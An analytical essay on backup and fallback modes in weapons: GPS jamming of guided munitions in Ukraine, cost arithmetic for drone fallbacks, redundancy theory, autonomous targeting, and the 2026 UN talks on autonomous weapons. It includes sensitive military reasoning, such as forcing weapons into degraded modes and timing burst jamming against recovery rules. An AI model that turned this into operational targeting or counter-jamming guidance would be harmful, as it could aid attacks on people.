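A weapon can depend on satellites without a pilot or any learned function. Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell, steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. It has a GPS receiver and an inertial unit, which estimates the shell's position by sensing its movements. *Excalibur*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons testing office (DOT&E), records that artillery units in Iraq had fired 87 of the shells by October 2010, with a reported accuracy better than 10 metres.

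Russia's ability to jam GPS was new for these weapons. Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, the share of confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 percent to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August. Crews went from needing about two shells for each hit to about 17.

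Kyiv Post, summarising the New York Times's account, adds that the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million between January and August. A fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 percent should have raised the cost about ninefold, to $2.75 million, so the two sets of figures probably come from different counts.

Accuracy fell so much that some error in the figures wouldn't account for the whole drop, but jamming may not explain all of it either. The Ukrainian assessments, which the Washington Post obtained and the Sun Journal republished, warn that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that observers didn't see where many of them landed. Some guided shells from other countries also became less effective, though they didn't use GPS. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have entered inaccurate coordinates or skipped some of the slow preparation the shell requires.

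### Falling back on inertial guidance

Jamming did a lot of damage to Excalibur's performance even though its inertial unit gave it a non-learned fallback. Such a fallback can be much less accurate than GPS, as the JDAM, an American guided bomb, shows. According to US Air Force figures quoted by Kyiv Post, half of these bombs should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS. With inertial guidance alone, half should land within 30 metres, if the flight lasts no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft gave the bomb an accurate starting position.

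If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance of landing within 10 metres of the target is:

with GPS: 1 − 0.5^(10 ÷ 5)² = 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

without GPS: 1 − 0.5^(10 ÷ 30)² = 1 − 0.5^0.11 = 7%

The fallback is nearly useless against a single vehicle that only a close hit would destroy. But the weapon still has about an 85 percent chance of landing within 50 metres, which may be good enough for a large depot. It isn't good enough if a school is 40 metres from the depot, so whether the fallback is acceptable depends on the target and what is near it.

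The JDAMs in Ukraine sometimes did much worse than this. The Ukrainian assessments describe misses ranging from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. With a working inertial fallback, a miss of a kilometre should almost never happen. The bombs may have been steering by false satellite signals, or Ukraine's Soviet-built aircraft may have given them an inaccurate starting position. Besides an inertial unit, a weapon needs a way to detect when satellite signals are unreliable and an accurate position to continue from.

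The manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May 2023. Russian countermeasures pushed the hit rate down again that summer, but it stayed above 60 percent for much of the year.

### Maps and unguided rockets

Having several kinds of navigation helps a weapon cope with jamming. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that the British Storm Shadow cruise missile is less vulnerable to jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. This makes the missile more likely to find its target, although Russian air defences still shoot some down.

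A force can also use unguided weapons. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked its allies for the M26, an old unguided rocket that scatters small bombs over a wide area. Jamming can't affect the M26 because it doesn't rely on a signal. Ukrainian gunners also went back to ordinary howitzer shells, which are quicker to prepare than Excalibur.

These are the clearest examples in the war of a simple weapon replacing a complicated one that had failed. They are reliable because each shot needs less precision, but this can put civilians at greater risk. Gunners need more ordinary shells to destroy the same target, and more of those shells miss. Some of a cluster rocket's small bombs fail to explode and can kill people long after the battle.

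### How much should the drone decide?

Some officials see autonomy as the only workable answer to jamming. If drones abandon their missions whenever they lose contact, an enemy can stop them by jamming their links. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

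Supporters also argue that autonomy can save lives. The Cipher Brief cites Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that attacks incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could let more drones through and kill more people on the ground. Kramer reports the broader argument that a weapon able to check its target before it strikes is safer than a shell that can't. This has some force when the alternative to a jammed Excalibur is a barrage of ordinary shells. But it assumes that the software identifies targets correctly, whereas a shell at least lands roughly where a person aimed it.

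Rights groups and the International Red Cross oppose AI weapons that leave people out of the decision. A jammed drone could still continue to a target that a human had already chosen, which is close to what most of these systems do now. Semafor describes drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose their own targets when jammed, but Meduza and The Cipher Brief report that armies mainly use autonomy for navigation and the final approach.

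Jamming is a strong argument for letting drones navigate and track targets on their own, but a much weaker one for letting them select targets. A drone can overcome most of the problem by comparing the ground with stored satellite pictures to find its way, then following the vehicle its pilot picked. It will miss some opportunities, such as a mobile radar that has moved since it was last seen. If an interceptor defending a patch of sky misses a target, a bomb could land on a city, so the case for letting it choose targets is stronger than for a drone hunting vehicles on a road.

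A rule that limits weapons to human-chosen targets must also define "chosen". A pilot who locks onto one truck has chosen a target. The Ukrainian drones that RBC-Ukraine describes fly to a designated grid square, where a neural network looks for a launcher or radar. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose a petrol station and left the drone to find a tank. In the test near Chasiv Yar, the drones would attack everything they saw within a marked area. Someone could call each of these a human choice. To exclude the Chasiv Yar test, the rule would have to limit the size of the area, the kinds of object the drone may attack and the time since a person last looked.

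## When does a backup cost more than it gives?

A fallback takes money, weight and training time that a military could use for something else. It also adds parts that can fail, and it can make people careless. For a cheap drone that flies once, these drawbacks can easily outweigh the benefit.

### A thousand cheap drones

Suppose a military has $2 million for attack drones (all figures here are invented). At $2,000 each, it can buy 1,000, and if half of them succeed, they destroy 500 targets. Adding a fallback mode raises the price by 15 percent, to $2,300, and the success rate to 55 percent. The same money then buys only about 870 drones, which destroy about 478 targets, fewer than before even though each drone is more likely to succeed.

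To break even, the success rate has to rise in the same proportion as the price:

50% × 1.15 = 57.5%

The backup's weight can raise the required hit rate. If the extra parts mean the drones must carry a smaller warhead, and one hit in ten no longer destroys its target, the required rate rises from 57.5 percent to about 64 percent (57.5 ÷ 0.9).

Whether a fallback is worth buying also depends on how often the plain drone succeeds, so the same fallback may be worth its price in one campaign but not in another. If the plain drone already succeeds 90 percent of the time, no fallback at this price can pay for itself, because the drone would have to succeed 103.5 percent of the time to break even. If smoke or jamming has cut the success rate to 20 percent, the fallback only has to raise it to 23 percent.

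The calculation assumes that money is the only limit. If a brigade has only enough crews to launch 800 drones, it can afford 800 of either type, and drones with the fallback give it 440 successes instead of 400.

The sum also counts all failures equally, although hitting a bus and killing the passengers is far worse than crashing in a field and wasting a $2,000 drone. Suppose 1 percent of the plain drones attack the wrong target, and the fallback halves that rate by holding fire when the software is in doubt. The 1,000 plain drones would make ten wrongful attacks, and the 870 drones with the fallback would make about four. The military would then give up 22 successes to avoid about six wrongful attacks, so the case for the fallback is much stronger than it appears from the success rates alone.

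### Why a ship is different

Suppose a warship costs $2 billion, carries 300 people, and can stop 98 percent of the missiles fired at it. A backup defence would cost $100 million and raise that rate to 99 percent. This is a poor purchase by the rule for drones, because it raises the price by 5 percent and the success rate by only about 1 percent.

But if every missile that gets through sinks the ship with everyone aboard, the backup saves one ship for every 100 missiles, or an average of $20 million and three lives per missile. After five missiles the backup has paid for itself, even without counting the lives saved.

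The drone buyer expects to lose every drone and wants as many successes as possible. The backup cuts failures in half, which helps a ship's captain, who has only one ship and wants as few failures as possible.

### Normal accidents

Another objection is that backups make a machine more complicated, and complicated machines have accidents that nobody foresees. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however careful people are. Complex means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't expect, and tightly coupled means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

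Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, using the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as his main example. Much of the equipment that failed there was meant to make the plant safer. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A safety valve then opened correctly to release pressure but stuck open, and its indicator also failed. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

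*When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) explains why backups in particular cause this kind of trouble. The monitor that chooses between two units has to be at least as reliable as the most important job it manages. Engineers can't achieve this by duplicating the monitor, because then they would need another device to choose between the duplicates. Handing the choice to a person doesn't always help. In 1989, one of the two engines on a British Midland airliner failed near Kegworth in England, and the pilot shut down the working one. He had ignored the vibration gauges, which had a reputation for being unreliable.

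Some more optimistic researchers study "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of design checks and testing, and in the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that every military unit with autonomous weapons could match the submarine service, and points out that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. But according to Downer, these researchers count redundancy among the main reasons for high-reliability organisations' success.

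*Machine Failing* objects that not every accident in a complex system is "normal" in Perrow's sense. In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The system's computer had been running for so long that a timing error made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer on that long. Regular restarts, a very simple fallback, would probably have prevented the failure.

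Perrow's argument is strongest against backups that are closely connected to the main mode, such as a second neural network that shares its sensors and votes on every target. The argument is weak against a hand crank or a timer that disarms a warhead, because these add few new connections. Scharre uses the theory to argue for a human backup who approves each attack and can stop the weapon when it goes wrong.

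### More guards, less security

People also behave differently when they know there is a backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan discussed this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after American nuclear plants had added guards in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways in which more guards could make a plant less secure.

Every part added to a machine brings its own dangers, just as each extra guard might turn out to be working for terrorists. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and on each flight an engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, about 101 flights in 100,000 end in disaster. A second engine cuts this to about 2.1. A third raises it to about 3, because there was already almost no chance that all the engines would stop, and the third is one more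 that can explode. If a weapon already fires reliably, a backup that can also fire it is like the third engine, since it mainly adds another way to fire by mistake.

Sagan's second mechanism is shirking. Guards may be less alert if they think a colleague will raise the alarm. An operator who knows that software checks every target may look less carefully, and the software's designers may be less careful because there is an operator. The third mechanism is overcompensation, or taking bigger risks because a backup makes them seem safe. A commander who trusts a drone's fallback might send it over a town he would otherwise avoid.

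*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) accepts that all this is possible but shows how much the result depends on the numbers assumed. Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack alone. Each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points, so six guards would have no chance of stopping it. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

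| Guards | Each new guard takes off 15 points | Each new guard takes off 15% | Each new guard takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that a plant should stop at two guards, while Bunn's milder assumption implies that six are better than two and do no harm. Extra guards could also make each guard more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if there were more of them.

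*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltration made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation didn't cause a collapse by itself. However, the simulation assumes that the plant keeps hiring guards without improving its ability to supervise them. It therefore shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

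Others think the warnings have gone too far. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argues that Sagan's article overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) calculate that a backup's value depends on its cost, the number of backups already in place and how prevalent shared failures are. They think engineers would do better to reduce those shared failures than to criticise redundancy in general.

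Bunn suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage. A military could run a similar test with a weapon by telling some crews that a backup is checking their targets, telling others that there is none, and comparing how many mistakes each group lets through.

### When the enemy chooses the mode

An enemy who learns that a weapon has a weaker mode will try to force it into that mode. Computer security engineers call a similar trick a downgrade attack, in which an intruder interferes with a connection until the two computers switch to an older, weaker form of encryption.

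Whether this makes the fallback a mistake depends on how well the weapon would have done without it. Suppose a drone succeeds 60 percent of the time in its main mode and 30 percent in its fallback. If heavy interference would cut the main mode to 10 percent, the fallback is worth having because it triples the drone's success rate. But light interference might trigger the switch when the main mode could still have managed 50 percent. The switch would then lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, twice as much as the interference alone would have.

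Attackers can exploit a safe state. If a gun holds fire whenever its sensors disagree, they will try to make the sensors disagree. Letting the weapon keep attacking can be worse. Scharre calls an uncrewed vehicle "fail-deadly" if it may select new targets once it is jammed.

Designers should therefore assume that the enemy decides when the weapon switches to its fallback and how long it stays there. A fallback that is acceptable for one engagement in 20 may be unacceptable for a whole battle. The fallback also shouldn't have looser targeting rules than the main mode, or an enemy could trigger it near civilians and blame the weapon's owner for the result.

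### Backups that exist on paper

A backup can also do harm before anyone uses the weapon, by giving officials a reason to approve a main mode that isn't good enough.

Downer describes how this can happen through ordinary engineering calculations. Engineers can multiply two failure rates to get an impressively small number without further tests, and the result looks like evidence even when the failures aren't independent.

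This kind of confidence has left aircrews unprepared. Airlines thought a Boeing 747 was so unlikely to lose all four engines that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. They restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the ash. In 1989, an engine exploded on a DC-10 and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. The crew had no training for this either, because the industry had thought it impossible.

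Airliners are still very safe, in large part because of redundancy. Downer notes that critics object to how people use backups in their calculations, and rarely to the backups themselves.

Because an operator can veto an autonomous weapon's choices, a military may be tempted to accept a recognition network that does badly in tests. The operator is then the main protection against wrongful attacks, though perhaps nobody has tested how many of the network's mistakes an operator catches. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for such a test. Scharre recalls that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A sensible rule would be to require the main mode to meet a minimum standard in tests with the fallback switched off.

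### Inside each weapon, or across the force?

A military can also get redundancy by buying several kinds of weapon. In the drone example, it could leave out the fallback and spend the same 15 percent of its budget, $300,000, on a second type of weapon, such as drones that pilots steer through a cable. The other $1.7 million buys 850 plain drones, which destroy 425 targets. The drones with a fallback destroy 478, so the second type has to destroy only 53 to match them. It is therefore the better buy if it costs less than about $5,600 per success, which is considerably more than the $4,000 per success of the plain drones.

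Mixing types also protects against a danger that Scharre stresses. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so if an enemy finds a way to fool one drone, all the others of its type are vulnerable too. People are more varied, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake. Identical backups inside one machine don't solve this. In 1996, the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke apart.

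Suppose an enemy has a 1 percent chance of being able to defeat any given type of drone. A force of 1,000 identical drones then has a 1 percent chance of losing all of them. If it has 500 each of two unrelated types, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1 in 10,000, although the chance of losing half rises to about 2 percent. The average loss is ten drones either way. The mixed force is much less likely to lose everything, but it requires two sets of spare parts, two training courses and smaller orders of each type.

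A mixed force doesn't protect people from a single drone that goes wrong. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, having another type nearby that would have identified the bus correctly doesn't help the passengers. Each drone therefore needs its own way to hold fire, disarm or land, but cheap drones can do without a second way to complete the mission as long as the force has one elsewhere.

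### Replacing a supplier

Two types of drone are less diverse than they look if both use software from the same company. The company may go bankrupt, refuse certain uses or fall out with the government, and the US military had a dispute of this kind in 2026.

The AI company Anthropic wanted to exclude surveillance and autonomous weapons from some military uses of its language model, Claude. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said it would not let a vendor insert itself into the chain of command. Anthropic replied that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the military had six months to phase out Claude. Anthropic said it would go to court.

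The Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude. Until shortly before, Claude had been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, mostly because they covered different parts of the job. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, indicated that the transition could take more than a month, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*. A contractor told Air Force Times that recertifying systems could take months. Users quoted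 by Capacity (2026) thought replacing Claude in all their work could take up to 18 months. Some of them didn't want to give Claude up, so they may have exaggerated the difficulty.

A drone is in a better position in one respect, because it carries its own copy of its recognition network, which would keep working if the supplier left. But the updates would stop, and the network would become less accurate as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage. To prepare for this, a military could secure the rights to the software and the training data. It could also have a few units regularly use a second supplier's model, so that the model is ready if the military has to switch to it.

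### Tanks with nobody in the turret

The M1E3, which the US Army is designing to succeed today's Abrams tank, has an uncrewed turret and a machine that loads the gun, according to Army Recognition's *M1E3 Abrams MBT*. This makes a manual backup harder to provide, because nobody is beside the gun to take over by hand. Like the current Abrams, the M1E3 isn't an autonomous weapon, but designers of autonomous weapons face the same difficulty.

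A backup can be very simple in a crewed turret. The training text *M2/M3 BRADLEY FIGHTING VEHICLE* describes a mechanical sight that lets the crew of the Bradley, an American infantry fighting vehicle, aim its gun in daylight if the main sight fails. The current Abrams has hand cranks as well. Crew members sitting in the hull can't look through a sight in the turret or reach a crank there. They depend on cameras, cables and motors, and one electrical fault could disable several of these at once.

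The crew also shrinks from four to three, because the tank no longer needs a loader. StrategyPage's *How An Autoloader Can Hurt M-1 Tanks* (2010) warned that smaller crews had caused many problems, most immediately with maintenance. Soviet designers had serious trouble with their autoloaders for more than a decade, and Grey Dynamics' *M1E3 Abrams* reports that the autoloader on an earlier experimental Abrams with a three-person crew was unreliable.

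In return, the crew is better protected. UNITED24 Media describes a heavily armoured capsule in the hull for all three crew members, away from the threats that usually target the turret. Drones and missiles that attack from above have made this protection more valuable. A crew must survive to use a hand crank, so giving it up could be the right choice even if the new turret breaks down more often than the old one.

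The design isn't final. Chomsky, in *U.S. Army shows M1E3 Abrams main battle tank concept with unmanned turret*, reports that an image the Army showed in 2026 has a clearly different turret from the test vehicle it displayed in January. The Army could still add a second camera with its own battery and its own cable to the hull. That might well not be worth adding to a $2,000 drone, but a tank is more like the ship because it has three people aboard who may need the gun to work.

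## What do military rules and treaty texts require?

The law mostly doesn't require autonomous weapons to have a backup. American military policy and the texts diplomats have drafted at the United Nations mainly concern whether an autonomous weapon can be stopped. A weapon that holds fire or destroys itself when its software fails can often comply without a second way to complete its mission. However, American safety reviews give designers a strong reason to add a backup.

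### End the attack or ask an operator

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that under the directive, if a weapon can't complete an engagement within its limits on time, area and conditions, it should end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

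Suppose a commander gives a drone one hour to attack armoured vehicles along a 5 km stretch of road. A headwind slows it down, and the hour runs out as it approaches a truck. The drone can turn away, or send its operator a picture and wait for an answer. If jamming has cut the link, it can only turn away. The rule therefore requires at least a safe state.

Even with a working link, the operator may do far less than a manual backup would require. For example, the operator might only allow another ten minutes and leave the software to identify the truck.

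A ship's gun could comply with the rule by ceasing fire even when a missile is 20 seconds away. The rule allows the navy to install a simpler firing program for that situation but doesn't require it.

The rule also does not help when the software picks the wrong target with high confidence inside the permitted area and within the hour, because nothing then triggers the weapon to stop. Testers have to find such errors beforehand. The directive requires tests against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. It also requires legal reviews of weapons that the department intends to buy or modify.

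A newer document, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers the testing of weapons that use AI or act autonomously. According to Oktenli, it directs testers to include deceptive inputs and electronic attack, and to explore failure states and degraded states throughout a system's life. A weapon without a fallback could still undergo these tests, because it might simply stop when degraded. If a weapon has a fallback, testing in a degraded state could show how often the fallback works after the main mode has failed.

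### Regaining permission to fire

Oktenli thinks both documents leave a gap because they address what a weapon does when its sensors or links fail, but don't make explicit how testers should check what happens when the signals return. A drone might correctly stop attacking when it loses its link and its satellite position, then resume as soon as it receives one good reading.

An enemy could exploit this by jamming in bursts. If the jammer runs for three seconds out of every four, a drone that regains permission after any clean reading can attack a quarter of the time, and the enemy decides when. Under Oktenli's rule, the drone loses permission immediately and regains it only after the evidence has stayed good for a while, or after an independent sensor or an operator has confirmed it. The permission should also lapse if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires.

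But if the drone needs ten seconds of clean signals to recover, an enemy can stop it from attacking at all by jamming for one second in every ten, which takes much less effort than jamming continuously.

Oktenli proposes addressing the worry about jamming by planning a useful degraded mode before the mission. In that mode, the drone might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return. It might also keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. The right recovery rule would depend on the weapon, since a gun facing a mass attack can't wait as long as a drone circling near civilians.

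He argues for his proposal without testing it, but the monitor in the pendulum experiment was also quicker to withdraw control than to restore it.

### How a safeguard reduces scrutiny

American safety reviews create an incentive to add a backup, as Nagy, a Navy research engineer, and Miller, a retired naval officer, explain in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021). The Navy organisation that certifies weapons as safe follows MIL-STD-882E, a Defense Department standard from 2012. Reviewers assess what could go wrong with every function of a weapon, how likely it is and how bad the result would be.

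If the danger is significant, reviewers can designate the function critical, and the standard then requires a thorough check of its code. Such a check is feasible for a program that people wrote line by line but impractical for a neural network, because nobody wrote the rule it uses.

Designers can avoid the code check by involving a person in the function. Nagy and Miller explain that criticality is tied to autonomy, meaning that the function operates without human intervention. Reviewers therefore rate a function that involves a person as less critical and no longer require the check.

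Take a network that distinguishes missile launchers from church steeples and hospital towers, and gets 90 percent of them right. The review would go roughly like this:

1. A mistake could destroy a hospital, so the consequences are severe.
2. One answer in ten is wrong, so a mistake is likely.
3. The network's answer leads directly to an attack, so the function is critical and needs a code check that nobody can usefully perform.
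4. The designers add an operator who looks at each target and can cancel the attack. The function becomes less critical, and the code check is no longer required.

The safeguard can also be another way to do the task. Nagy and Miller apply their method to package-delivery robots that use learned software for some of the work. They list seven control-screen features that reduce the robots' autonomy. Two of them, cancelling a delivery and aborting the operation, only stop the robot. Others let the user steer it by hand, check the recipient by eye, or switch recognition and navigation from the learned function to a traditional method, which is a non-learned fallback mode.

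Designers who want to avoid an impossible code check have good reason to provide a manual backup or a simpler program, though a cancel button might be enough.

The danger is that the weapon gets an easier review without becoming much safer. The network in the example gets 100 out of 1,000 identifications wrong. An operator who catches 90 of these errors leaves ten, while one who trusts the machine and catches only 20 leaves 80. Both operators are involved, but only the first one's involvement is a good reason to relax the review. Nagy and Miller include excessive trust in the system among the failures reviewers should consider, so a careful reviewer would want to know how many mistakes the operator catches.

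They also suggest looking for tasks that can be done in only one way. They write that such a single point of failure might even stop a weapon from being certified. Their proposal for how to carry out a review comes close to requiring redundancy, but it is not official Navy policy.

### What the UN draft would require

The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the rules on scattered mines. The group's December 2025 rolling text would have states provide for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism.

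The "and/or" means that a weapon needs only one way to stop. A drone with no radio could comply by blowing itself up after 20 minutes, although nobody could call it off before then. A drone that an operator can switch off by radio could comply without an onboard timer, but it would have no way to stop once jamming cut the link. The clause also follows the word "should", which is weaker than "must" or "shall".

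The existing rules on scattered mines are stricter in this respect because they require each mine to have a backup in case it fails to self-destruct, though that backup is also meant to make the weapon harmless.

Other parts of the draft would restrict fallbacks that keep attacking. One clause would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. Another would require states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A cruder program that takes over when the main software fails would have to meet the same conditions, so the draft is a reason to leave out a backup that can't tell a troop carrier from a bus on a busy road.

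The draft mostly treats people as supervisors. States should provide understandable displays, reduce automation bias as far as possible, and train personnel to understand what the autonomous functions can and can't do. An operator could complete that training without ever identifying a target unaided, the skill most needed for a manual backup.

### What changed in September 2026

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts produced a new draft in July 2026 and had until 4 September to agree on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's detailed measures on human control and its requirements for testing in realistic and varied conditions. The draft would also have required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

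The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. A weapon aimed at the bus may strike after it has stopped being a military target, whereas a warship remains one. The second rule would make identification easier for any fallback, because a simple program or a hurried operator is more likely to recognise a warship than to know who is on a bus.

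On 1 September, the draft still listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon as part of human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The text shrank over the next few days. In the machine transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains why he removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

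The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists material cut from the final version, including references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

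The loss of "reliability" matters for fallbacks because a duty to identify targets reliably enough would at least have given states a reason to ask whether a weapon needed a backup to meet it.

The deactivation clause may well have survived, but the accounts cited here don't prove it. Human Rights Watch doesn't include it among the cuts. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a meeting the following week, France listed several missing elements, such as the December draft's limit on weapons changing their own mission parameters, but didn't mention deactivation. However, Panama complained at the same meeting that some practical measures on human judgement and control had disappeared.

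### When a fallback makes a weapon autonomous

The September talks also produced an interpretation that could affect how designers choose a fallback. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record hours before the adoption that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function.

Under the chair's reading, a drone that a pilot normally flies by video would count as an autonomous weapon if its software selected a new target whenever the link failed, even if the pilot kept control on 99 missions out of 100. If the drone landed instead, that fallback wouldn't make it an autonomous weapon.

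The chair also distinguished between specific targets that people have chosen and categories of target. If the people planning an attack identify a particular formation of vehicles, they have determined the targets. If they only specify a category, and the system works out which objects belong to it and attacks them, the weapon is still autonomous. The drones near Chasiv Yar, which reportedly attacked whatever they found in an area, would count as autonomous under this distinction, but a drone that loses its signal and finishes an attack on the truck its pilot had selected probably wouldn't.

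If binding rules follow this description, manufacturers will have a reason to choose the more limited response to jamming. The description is still a working one. Türkiye stated before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and shouldn't be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### The November conference

The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But the members decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block a mandate.

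The positions that governments and the Red Cross took between August and September were far apart.

| Participant | What it wanted next |
|---|---|
| Russia | More discussion but no new restrictions, with each state deciding how to exercise human control |
| United States | Several years of detailed work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges of national practice |
| India | More discussion, without stigmatising new technology |
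| Türkiye | No binding treaty, nor any step towards one |
| Switzerland | Negotiations on a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| Austria and South Africa | A mandate to negotiate |
| ICRC | Negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027 |

The Russian and American positions would leave decisions about fallbacks largely to each military. Austria objected that another round of discussion wouldn't settle the issues still open after a decade of talks, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

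The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews, the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia had opposed binding rules.

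The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, writes in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) that Russia dragged out the UN talks on autonomous weapons to resist tighter limits. It also reports that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. Ukraine, which has tried out autonomous attack drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

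Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. The agreement to keep working until 2028 creates no new restrictions by itself, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

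Governments are expanding their use of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the United States wants a new headquarters for its drone forces to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The headquarters' approved mission includes building cheap uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange". This emphasis on cost will make it harder to justify paying for a backup that no rule requires.
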